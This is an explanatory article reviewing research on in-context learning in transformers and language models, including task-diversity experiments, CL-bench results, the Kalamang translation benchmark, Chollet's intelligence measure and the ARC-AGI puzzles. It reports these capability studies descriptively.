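This is compatible with Goddard's findings. Every arrow in that experiment requires the same method, linear regression, so a network that has learned the method can apply it in a new direction. Fitting a line plus a wave requires a method that fitting either one alone does not. Garg and colleagues found an intermediate case. Their transformer, trained on functions computed by small neural networks, could also learn linear functions, but slowly, with an error of 0.34 after 20 examples and 0.01 after 100. Yadlowsky and colleagues saw similar partial transfer and think it occurs because small neural networks can approximate straight lines. We can therefore infer little about novelty from the number of training tasks unless we also know how many different methods those tasks require.

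### How the ability appears and fades

In all these experiments, every training sequence was an exercise in learning from examples. GPT-3 could learn from its context even though it was trained on ordinary text, which isn't arranged that way. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for the features of ordinary data that could explain this.

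The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence consisted of eight labeled drawings and a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels in its weights. If the ninth character had already appeared in the sequence, the network could also copy the label from there. To separate these strategies, the test used two characters that the network had never seen, randomly labeled 0 and 1 in each sequence. Labels memorized during training didn't help on this test, and guessing would be right half the time.

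Copying from the context became stronger when more of the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the ninth character had already appeared three times. It also strengthened as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the drawings. With more characters, each one appeared less often, so memorizing its label became less useful. Making the drawings of each character more varied also favored copying, because it hampered memorizing more.

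Most of the networks ended up with only one of the two strategies, but they kept both when character frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1, in which the second most common item appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in natural languages are close to this. Text is also bursty. A surname may be absent from almost every document and appear 40 times in one. Training on large amounts of text therefore favors both memorizing common words and looking back through the document for rare ones, which is a plausible origin for in-context learning in language models.

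Chan's group stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning rose to a peak and then faded as the networks came to rely on memorized labels, even though the training error kept falling.

Deeper networks did not prevent the decline. More characters and a moderate Zipf distribution slowed it, and a penalty on large weights stopped it for as long as the researchers trained the networks. Singh and colleagues suspect that the two strategies compete for space inside the network, since networks with longer vectors retained the ability better.

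Wurgaft and colleagues also reproduced the fading, and their account explains it. The longer training continues, the more a small gain in accuracy matters relative to the complexity of the solution. They also predicted, and found, that the time before memorizing takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. This may be why large language models seem unaffected. Singh and colleagues, who ran no experiments on such models, noted in 2023 that nobody had documented the fading in them and thought the many rare words in text might be the reason. They warned that small language models trained for very long could still be at risk.

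### Training networks to adapt

Researchers can train networks directly to adapt in context, instead of hoping that the ability will arise by itself. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, did this for a skill that critics had long said neural networks lacked, combining known parts in new ways. They taught 25 people a small invented language in which words stood for colored circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. Another word, "kiki", swapped the outputs of the phrases on either side of it. After 14 examples, the participants had to interpret ten new phrases and got 80.7% right.

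The network was a transformer with only 1.4 million weights. It was trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language, and then tested on the language from the human experiment, which it had not seen before. It got 82.4% right. This is close to the human score partly by design, because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. A better measure of the network's ability is its accuracy when it always gave its highest-probability answer, which was 100% in the best of ten training runs.

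The same approach nearly eliminated errors on one established test, in which a network sees a single example of the command "jump" and must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, and the meta-trained one 0.22%. But the meta-trained network got everything wrong on commands that required longer outputs than any in training, and on sentences with new structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its words and combinations are new, but that it won't by itself enable a standard network to handle episodes of a different kind.

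In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a meta-trained network could combine rules about colors and animals in pairings that were missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when related examples were grouped in blocks than when they were mixed.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tried meta-learning on a far larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, had 353 million weights, which is not small, but it too started from scratch, and the researchers controlled its tasks. It moved through simulated 3D rooms containing objects that obeyed partly hidden rules. For instance, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and a new object appear. After each trial of 10 to 40 seconds, the room was reset but AdA kept its memory, so it could experiment in early trials and apply what it had found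 in later ones.

AdA improved with further trials on more than 80% of 1,000 tasks outside its training set, without any change to its weights. On 30 hand-made tasks, its median score rose at least as steeply as that of human players over the first few trials. Comparing the scores themselves is less reliable, because the human players complained of lag. In one task that people solved and AdA did not, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training.

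AdA adapted quickly at test time after training for 100 billion steps, which is over a century of game time even if each step was only one frame at 30 frames per second. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts prior experience against a learner, so by that definition, needing three tries, as people did, doesn't make AdA as efficient as a person. People also have a lifetime of experience, but they didn't get it in these rooms.

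AdA networks of the same size did better after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the bigger pool. AdA also learned much less from tasks chosen at random than from tasks chosen to be just within its current ability. Similarly, the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on linear functions of 50 inputs barely began to learn them in 500,000 steps unless it started with simpler functions.

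### Architecture or breadth of training

Architecture affects how easily a network acquires the ability to learn in context. Chan and colleagues gave their Omniglot data to recurrent networks, an older design that carries a running summary along the sequence, and these never beat chance. AdA could not adapt with a plain recurrent memory either, but adding attention to that memory recovered most of the transformer's performance. Recurrent networks can still learn to learn, since Hochreiter and colleagues trained one in 2001 that did so with quadratic functions. Attention seems to make the ability arise more readily, including from data that allow it but don't require it.

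Language models already have attention, and in these experiments the same kind of transformer memorized or adapted depending on what it trained on and for how long. This is strong evidence against the idea that transformers have a fixed inability to adapt. Narrow training is a better explanation for failures to adapt, and more data doesn't necessarily make training broader. Below the task-diversity threshold, more data about the same tasks made networks worse at new ones.

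Whether the lag in language models will last depends a lot on what kind of novelty real work involves. If unfamiliar tasks mostly resemble new linear functions, which vary endlessly but can all be solved by one method, then moderately broad training may cover almost everything. If they more often resemble a line plus a wave, developers will have to keep training models in new methods, at the kind of cost per field that the ARC Prize Foundation described. The experiments on small networks can't establish which case is more common.

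The numbers from these experiments also don't carry over to language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a collection of text into tasks, so we can't say whether a given model is above or below a threshold. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to make their experiment more like language by turning its numbers into tokens, but could not get the network to learn.

The failures may carry over to current models even less well than the successes. Nearly all these networks had to answer in a single pass and could not write down a guess and check it. A reasoning model that sees points from a line plus a wave can fit the line, list the residuals and notice that they repeat. It would then be combining two familiar methods in its context, which Yadlowsky's transformer could not do because it had no intermediate steps to work in.

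## Tests of language models on new rules, languages and documents

To find out what a language model learns from its context, researchers have to test it on material it could not have learned in training. They have used familiar labels with swapped meanings, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the laws of countries that don't exist. A wrong answer on these tests is clearly a failure to adapt only if the model did not work out the rule. The model may instead have overlooked a line in a long document, or had all the facts it needed and reasoned badly from them.

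### Do examples teach a task or identify it?

Suppose a model sees 16 film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and then labels a new one correctly. It may have learned the task from the examples, or it may have already known the task and needed the examples only to see which task the user wanted. Random labels should separate these possibilities, because they teach nothing about how reviews and labels go together. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) reports that accuracy barely fell with random labels on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer.

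Wies, Levine and Shashua gave this reading a theoretical basis in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023). They proved that a model can efficiently pick up a task from a prompt if the training text is a mixture of tasks that includes it. They described this as identifying the task more than learning it. Like the similar account by Xie and colleagues, the proof doesn't cover tasks outside the mixture.

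Measuring only accuracy can also hide learning. Suppose that after seeing the random labels, a model assigns 99% probability to the labels being meaningless and 1% to the usual task, in which the new review would have a 90% chance of being positive. Its probability for "positive" is then 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.504. The examples have lowered that probability from 0.9 to 0.504, but "positive" is still the more probable answer, so accuracy doesn't change.

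Swapped labels are a sharper test because the examples follow a definite rule that contradicts the familiar one. If the prompt labels every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive", a model that follows the examples will get most answers wrong by the usual labels. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that small models ignored the swap and large ones followed it. When all the labels were swapped, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 by the usual labels fell from 90% to 22.5%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model was applying the new rule most of the time. It was also mainly the larger models that could learn labels such as "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning in this setting. Extra training in following instructions improved this ability but strengthened the models' reliance on the usual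 meanings of labels even more.

A model can follow the swap most of the time without having learned it completely. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models from the LLaMa and Falcon families usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with normal ones, even at the largest number of examples tested. Errors on this test indicate incomplete learning, because a short review contains little to miss and takes little reasoning to label. However, all the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier and answered immediately.

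### Hundreds of examples

If the usual meaning of a label is only a strong prior, enough examples should overcome it. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context could hold a million tokens. The model did badly on financial news when given a few examples with swapped labels, but with hundreds of examples it was nearly as accurate as it was with normal labels.

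The researchers also used tasks for which ordinary text offers little help. In one, the model had to assign lists of up to 64 numbers to two classes separated by a hidden linear rule. Given enough examples, it did nearly as well as a standard algorithm that copies the labels of the most similar lists. In another, the model read 20 binary digits and had to write whether the number of ones so far was odd or even after each digit. With thousands of examples in its context, it beat a transformer as large as a mid-sized GPT-2 that the researchers had trained from scratch on 20 times as many examples. The format made the task easier, because each answer depended only on the previous answer and the next digit. Translation from English into Bemba and Kurdish also kept improving as the researchers added sentence pairs, up to almost a thousand.

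These results show that a model from early 2024 could learn in context rules that barely appeared in its training text, but that it learned some of them slowly. A person would probably find the odd-or-even pattern within a handful of examples. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, a learner that needs thousands of examples is inefficient, however well it does in the end.

High accuracy on one kind of input also doesn't prove that a model has found the rule. Adrian de Wynter (2025) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* with nearly 1.9 million predictions from each of four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The nine tasks came from the theory of formal languages and computation, and included deciding whether a binary string has an even number of ones, reversing a string, following a path through a maze, and working out the balance of a vending machine. Such tasks have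 exact rules, and a program can generate endless new test items. De Wynter varied the number of examples from none to 100, the style and wording of the prompt, and how far the test items differed from the examples. In one version, random words replaced the instructions, so only the examples carried information.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples and was often highest with 50 or 100. The differences between models and between wordings also shrank, and even prompts full of random words eventually produced similar accuracy, so the models were learning from the examples. But accuracy fell when the test items came from a different distribution, especially with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Scores also differed considerably between tasks that are almost the same in theory. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but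 that it relies on regularities in the prompt and generalizes to unseen tasks only to a limited degree.

A learner that had grasped "count the ones" would apply the rule whatever the strings looked like, so most of these errors suggest that the models had learned something narrower. Some errors may instead come from poor execution, just as people who know what an even number is still miscount long strings. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and none was a reasoning model, so the study can't show whether newer models have the same weakness.

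### One grammar book

People can learn a task from an explanation as well as from examples, and an explanation may replace hundreds of examples. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can learn this way. It uses Kalamang, a language that fewer than 200 people speak in Indonesian Papua and that is almost absent from the internet. The models could use a grammar of several hundred pages by the linguist Eline Visser, along with a word list and a few hundred translated sentences.

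One of the researchers learned Kalamang from the same materials to provide a human comparison. The scores use chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Direction | Best model, 2023 | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

Models in 2023 could take in only part of the material at once. In early 2024, Google put the whole book into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported that the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. The result became a well-known example of a model learning a language from a book.

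In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the book's explanations of grammar separately from its translated example sentences. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences, and the results for Nepali and Guarani were similar. A small conventional translation model fine-tuned on the sentences did about as well as a language model given the book.

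The explanations were more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or labeling the parts of each word. Since the models could use some of what they read about grammar, their trouble using it to translate better looks more like a failure to apply rules than a failure to read them. The measure is also partly responsible. Better grammar adds little to a chrF score, because a translation with the right words in the wrong order keeps most of its short character sequences. The experiments used models from 2024, so they don't show how well later reasoning models can apply a grammar.

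### CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University built a much broader test than learning Kalamang from a grammar book, published as *CL-bench* in February 2026. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. The contexts average 10,400 tokens, and the longest reach 65,000. They use "context learning" to mean acquiring and applying new knowledge from complex documents, and "in-context learning" only for picking up patterns from a few examples. Both count as in-context learning in the broad sense.

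For each context, experts wrote or collected material that models were unlikely to know. Some is fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country or a new programming language. Some alters real material, for example by changing scientific definitions, and the rest comes from obscure or very recent sources. The experts then wrote up to 12 tasks per context, with an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria per task. About half the tasks build on earlier ones. Each context and its tasks took around 20 hours of work.

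GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. Dou and colleagues compared its judgments with those of two other models and had people check 100 of them, and in both cases agreement was above 90%. When they removed the contexts from 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of them. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *CL-bench*, describes the benchmark as a measure of learning from context instead of recall. The 0.9% result is better evidence that recall is not enough than that the tasks require learning. For example, answering a question about a table of figures requires the table, but may not require learning a new skill.

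At launch, the ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 came first with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. GPT-5.2, although newer than GPT-5.1, solved 18.1%. The models did worst when they had to find a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%. They did much better at looking up and applying legal provisions, where GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Scores also fell as contexts got longer. Most models dropped from about 25–35% on contexts below 4,000 tokens to 5–10% on those above 32,000.

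### A correct answer that failed

In one of the tasks on finding patterns in data, for example, the context is a table of an electron's position over time as it follows a helical path through a magnetic field. The table has 1,000 rows and four columns, headed t, x, y and z. The user asks for the angle at which the electron entered the field, to three significant figures.

The model also receives instructions to act as an expert in finding the equations behind raw data. It has three modes of work, with conditions for choosing between them. It must name the mode in its first line, briefly justify its choice and the values it derives, avoid small talk, and typeset all mathematics in LaTeX.

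Since z increases almost in proportion to t, the magnetic field can be assumed to run along the z-axis. In the first time step, which lasts 1.4305 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, the electron moves 1.2746 × 10⁻⁴ meters along z, so its speed along the field is

1.2746 × 10⁻⁴ / 1.4305 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 8.91 × 10⁶ m/s

The same division gives 4.54 × 10⁶ m/s for x and 5.71 × 10⁴ m/s for y. Combining these by Pythagoras gives a speed across the field of 4.54 × 10⁶ m/s, because the y part is too small to matter. The angle is then

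θ = arctan(4.54 / 8.91) ≈ 27.0°

GPT-5.2 chose the right mode, did this calculation and answered 27.0°. Of the thirteen criteria for the answer, three concerned the speeds along z, x and y, two concerned the formula and value for the speed across the field, and two concerned the use of the arctangent and the final angle. Four more required the answer to have exactly three significant figures, name the quantity sought and give a formula for it, show the calculation, and put the final equations on separate lines. The last two required it to explain why the field could be taken to run along z and to state the units assumed for the columns.

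GPT-5.2 failed the last two. It assumed without explanation that the field ran along z, and it never said that the columns were in seconds and meters, though it gave its speeds in meters per second, so the task counted as unsolved. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that these are lapses in scientific communication, not calculation errors. The physics is in any textbook, so the model already had it in its weights. Because it needed the context only for the numbers and the instructions, its partial failure to follow the instruction to give a rationale is almost no evidence about its ability to learn.

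Gemini 3 Pro's failure on another task is more relevant. The model was given the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. A user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind and told the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro detected that the function was missing and refused to use it. It then had to write a safe alternative, but it left out the required airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria. The model had learned enough of the manual to detect a false command, but not enough, or not reliably enough, to write a complete procedure.

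### Near misses

Under all-or-nothing grading, a model can miss few criteria and still fail most tasks. With 16.6 independent criteria per task, a model that met 95% of them would solve only about 43% of tasks (0.95^16.6). Similarly, if the grader wrongly rejected 1% of met criteria, about 15% of perfect answers would fail.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the individual criteria but solved 22.6% of the tasks. It missed exactly one criterion on 281 tasks, about 15% of the total. If it had met those criteria too, it would have solved about 37% of the tasks.

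They then sorted the criteria into those about the content of an answer, such as a figure or a verdict, and those about the local rules it must follow, called specifications. A manual might require a log to include the exact phrase "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever an event number is missing. A model that reports the missing number without the phrase gets the content right but fails the specification. Specifications accounted for 75% of the criteria missed in the 281 near misses, compared with at least 55% of all criteria.

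Zhong's group traced 95.5% of the specifications to the task or its context, but only 23.3% were apparent from the user's question. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to list the rules an answer must follow, its lists covered 94.4% of the criteria of this kind. Finding relevant passages for the model, or making it review its answer in a general way, improved the score by less than one percentage point at best.

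The researchers next had the model write such a list before answering, then check its draft against the list and fix any violations. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%. Using lists from other tasks instead lowered the score below 22.6%, so the benefit came from the specific rules and not just from the extra work. However, the researchers also showed the model sample lists from other tasks, which may have taught it something about what this kind of grader checks.

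This is good evidence that many CL-bench failures, though not all, come from incomplete attention to the context. Even with the list, the model left more than 70% of tasks unsolved and missed 19% of the individual criteria. In the error analysis by Dou and colleagues, where one answer can have several faults, 55% of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring something in the context, 62% involved misusing it, and 35% involved format errors. "Misusing" covers both rules the model misunderstood and rules it understood but applied badly. The low scores on finding patterns in data may include both failures to learn and mistakes in calculation.

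### The newest scores

*From Context to Skills* (2026), by another group, also reports better results from turning the context into explicit guidance, written as "skills" that the model can use when it answers. The table shows the percentage of CL-bench tasks solved in the main tests from 2026.

| Published | Model | On its own | With rules or skills written out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 23.7 | not tested |
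| February | Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | not tested |
| April | GPT-5.1 | 21.1 | 25.8 |
| April | GPT-5.2 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| July | GPT-5.1, medium reasoning effort | 22.6 | 28.1 |
| July | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 22.3 |

All these models date from late 2025, so even the July results don't show how well the best models of December 2026 would do.

Scores from different graders are not comparable either. *Shapley Context Pruning* (July 2026) used GPT-5.4 as the grader, and the pass rates of five unaided models fell to between 1.7% and 6.6%. GPT-5.4 itself got 3.7%. The paper suggests that GPT-5.4 may be a stricter grader, and also mentions format errors in that model's answers. Scores that can change this much with the grader are a poor basis for precise claims about how much models learn.

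Models also struggle with everyday material. *CL-bench Life*, published in April 2026 by the Tencent and Fudan team, has 405 tasks based on group chats, personal notes, activity logs and similar records. In one, the model has to read a long chat about a book club dinner and work out the final date and place, who is coming, and whether the plan meets the members' wishes. GPT-5.4 did best with 19.3%, and the average of ten models was 13.8%. In group chats, models often confused who was who. Reconstructing a plan from scattered messages requires careful reading and reasoning but not learning a new rule, so this test is weaker evidence about adaptation than the original CL-bench.

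*CLBench-V* (July 2026) is designed to separate the causes of failure. Its contexts include charts, maps and document pages, and its tasks have three levels. The first level requires only finding evidence in the context, the second requires using new information, and the third requires learning new knowledge and transferring it. If a model passes the first two levels but fails the third, it has a problem with learning that poor reading alone can't explain.

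Dou and colleagues did not test people on CL-bench. The experts who wrote the material already know it, and newcomers may lack the background to understand it. CL-bench shows that models of late 2025 did not reliably follow every detail of unfamiliar documents, but without a human score it can't show that they did worse than people. The Kalamang test is better evidence on this point because it includes a human score, though from only one learner.

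### Context compared with fine-tuning

A company that wants a model to know its manuals can put them in the context each time or fine-tune the model on them, which means training it further so that the knowledge goes into its weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024.

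The researchers invented facts, many using nonsense words so that the models could not already know them. One group of models received the facts in context, and the other through fine-tuning. The test questions required simple inferences. For example, if femp are more dangerous than glon, then glon are less dangerous than femp. Similarly, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp.

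Given the same information, the models generally made such inferences better when it was in context than when they were fine-tuned on it. The difference was largest on a set of descriptions of fictional celebrities. A model with the descriptions in context could almost always produce the name from the description, while a model fine-tuned only from name to description almost never could. Fine-tuned models did manage some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

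The fine-tuned models had stored the facts, so their errors came from failing to infer what followed from them. A model with the sentence in its context can use it in either direction, which may be why context did better. For this kind of learning, context was more flexible than the weights, though less lasting. Lampinen's group partly remedied the problem by having a model reason in context about the training documents and write down what followed from them, then adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on the expanded data generalized much better.

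## Grid puzzles: the design and results of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's 2019 grid puzzles are much smaller than the documents in CL-bench and contain no words, and people can attempt them under much the same conditions as models. They have become a standard test. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), four leading AI companies reported scores on them in 2025. Chollet designed the puzzles to put a definition of intelligence into practice, and that definition explains most of their unusual features.

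### A formula for learning efficiency

Because developers can buy skill with training data or built-in knowledge, Chollet divided a system's achievement by what it had to work with. For a single task, the main part of the formula is

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much what the test requires differs from what works on the training examples.

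Chollet illustrates that distance with points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. The simplest fit to the training data left out information that the test required.

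The full formula, with GD, P and E for the three quantities, is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, ω is the value we place on solving it, and p(C) is the probability of a possible course of training C. The sum includes only courses that end in success, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets less credit.

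Chollet measured all three quantities by the length of programs. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) the length of the shortest program that produces s from t. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, F the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples, and A the system before training. Then

P = [H(S) − H(S | A)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | F, A) / H(S)

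E adds up how much each new piece of data reduces the information the system still lacks, also as a fraction of H(S).

Suppose H(S) is 100 bits. One system has 80 built in, gets 10 from the examples and has to bridge a gap of 10. A second system has 30 built in, gets 40 from the examples and has to bridge a gap of 30. If both solve the task, the first scores 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.11 and the second 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 0.43. They have the same skill, but by this definition the second is nearly four times as intelligent. A system that could do the task before training would have no gap to bridge and would score close to zero.

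Nobody computes this score, because no procedure can find H, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, for every string. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. The formula also requires knowing how much of each solution the system had at the start, which nobody can work out for a language model with billions of weights. Chollet suggested that developers could aim for a "computable approximation", and acknowledged that the puzzles come with no measurement of how much generalization they require.

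A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Asking whether models can adapt to new tasks requires only the second, weaker claim.

### How the puzzles apply the definition

Since Chollet could not measure priors and experience, he tried to keep them low and roughly equal for every test-taker. The fraction of puzzles solved would then mostly reflect the ability to generalize.

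The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, had 1,000 tasks, with 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation, and 200 that Chollet kept private. A task shows about three pairs of input and output grids, and then a new input for which the solver has to construct the output. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors. The solver has to choose the size of the output and get every cell right. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test grid, and the ARC Prize Foundation later allowed two.

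To limit how much experience could help, Chollet gave every task its own rule, so that practice on one task would not reveal the rule of another. People wrote most of the tasks by hand because a developer who worked out how a puzzle-generating program operated could solve all its puzzles. Chollet kept a set of test tasks private so that developers could not solve them themselves and program in the answers.

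To limit the prior knowledge the puzzles require, Chollet relied on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology about the basic notions people have very early in life. These notions include objects that hold together and affect one another by contact, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry or being inside something. The puzzles use no language, arrows or pictures of familiar things, so neither a person's schooling nor a model's training text should give much of an advantage.

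One of Chollet's puzzles about contact has a red object that moves towards a blue one until they touch. In a simplified version, the first example has a red bar on the left and a blue bar on the right, with three empty cells between them. In the output, the red bar is next to the blue one. With 0 for an empty cell, 1 for blue and 2 for red, the row with the bars changes like this:

2 2 0 0 0 1 1 → 0 0 0 2 2 1 1

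This fits "move red three cells to the right", "move red to the right until something stops it" and many other rules. In the second example, blue is above red with two empty cells between them, and red moves up two cells. That rules out any rule with a fixed distance or direction. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both examples. In the test grid, blue is to the left of red with five empty cells between them, so red should move five cells to the left, although neither example showed a move in that direction or of that distance.

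To find this rule, a solver has to treat adjacent red cells as one object, expect it to keep its shape as it moves, and understand contact. A person can see all this at a glance. A language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits, so two cells that touch vertically may be 30 tokens apart. As with GPT-3's word chunks, some failures may come from this awkward input more than from an inability to learn. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu (2026) points out that researchers had rarely treated these puzzles as a vision problem.

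### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

By 2024, ARC-AGI-1 had known weaknesses. The entries to a 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations, so the solved tasks evidently did not require much insight. ARC Prize (2024) also acknowledged that the evaluation sets differed in how hard they were for people, so their scores were not directly comparable.

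The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the format but made the tasks more complex and the difficulty more even across the evaluation sets. In many of the new tasks, several rules interact or one step depends on the result of another. In others, the grid includes a key needed to solve it. For example, a shape's color might depend on how many holes it has, with a legend in the corner showing which color goes with each number. Randomly combining operations is much less likely to produce such a rule.

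ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private tasks and 120 semi-private ones. The Foundation publishes neither set, but the semi-private tasks could leak because it has to send them to commercial models through the companies' online interfaces. It uses the private tasks only for contest entries that run offline.

### How well people do

Two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. Between them, they solved every task. The 98% score became a common figure for human performance, but in a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University, crowd workers averaged only 64% on the public evaluation set.

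The two human scores come from different task sets, which may explain some of the difference. But 98% is what one capable person can score, while 64% is closer to what an ordinary paid participant scores. A model that scored 80% would be well behind the capable person but well ahead of the ordinary participant.

For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation tested members of the public with no special expertise. It reports a human score of 100% because it kept only tasks that at least two people solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one. No single person had to solve every task. In May 2025, ARC Prize described a collection of very difficult tasks that the selection had excluded.

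The average person solved about 53% of the semi-private tasks, or perhaps fewer, though the news site The Decoder gives the human average as 60%. An average of 53% is compatible with a human score of 100%. If every tester had a 50% chance at every task and eight people tried each one, at least two would succeed on about 96% of the tasks, and discarding the rest would produce a score of 100%.

The 100% figure supports the Foundation's claim that people can solve these tasks without training. It doesn't show that most people find the tasks easy, and a model that scores 60% is not 40 points below a typical person.

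### Program search

In 2019, Chollet thought that no existing machine-learning technique could make meaningful progress on the puzzles, and suggested writing a system that searches for programs instead. The developer writes a list of basic operations, such as "rotate the grid", "keep the largest object" or "move this object until it touches that one". The system then tries combinations of these operations on the example inputs, keeps those that produce the correct output for every example, and runs the best ones on the test input.

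This approach won the 2020 contest by solving about 20% of the private tasks. With 100 operations, there are a million possible sequences of three and ten billion of five, so the search usually can't find long programs. It also fails if the list lacks an operation that the puzzle needs. A search that can only move objects by fixed distances would never find the rule for the red and blue puzzle. One with "move until contact" on its list could solve it almost at once, but then, in Chollet's terms, the developer has supplied much of the solution as a prior.

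### Training on the puzzle itself

In June 2024, the ARC Prize contest offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private tasks, but nobody claimed it. The best score was 33% when the contest began. The ARChitects won with 53.5%, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*, and another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but was not eligible for a prize because it didn't publish its code.

The ARChitects relied on test-time training, which means briefly updating a model's weights on the examples of the very task it is about to solve. The team starts with a language model that it has already fine-tuned on many similar puzzles. Given a new puzzle with three example pairs, a typical version of the method works like this:

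1. It turns the puzzle into practice problems by hiding the output of one example and using the other two as demonstrations. Three pairs give three practice problems.
2. It makes more problems by rotating and reflecting all the grids of a problem together. With eight orientations, the three problems become 24. Swapping colors consistently and changing the order of the examples gives thousands more.
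3. It takes gradient steps on these problems, so that the weights come to favor the puzzle's rule.
4. It has the updated model answer the real test input, often in several orientations, turns the answers back, and picks the one that the model finds most probable across all of them.

The extra problems are valid because each keeps a consistent rule. If shapes fall to the bottom in the original puzzle, they slide to the left in every grid after a quarter turn clockwise. But the developers have to know that rotation and recoloring preserve a puzzle's logic, so people supply this prior too.

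In 2024, the ARChitects trained the model on several test puzzles together. The following year, they switched to a separate training run for each puzzle and used more data and longer training beforehand (the ARChitects, 2025).

Test-time training adapts a model quickly to an unfamiliar task, but it is not in-context learning, because it changes the weights w in f(w, c) as well as the context c. Its success showed that a language model could learn the rules of these puzzles from a few examples, but not that it could do so with fixed weights.

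### OpenAI's o3

Evidence that a model with fixed weights could solve these puzzles came on December 20, 2024, when ARC Prize announced what it called a breakthrough by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computing, which allowed it to try far more lines of reasoning on each puzzle.

OpenAI trained o3 partly on puzzles from the public training set. Chollet intended that set for practice, so this was allowed, but it means that the format and the kinds of rules in the test puzzles were not new to o3.

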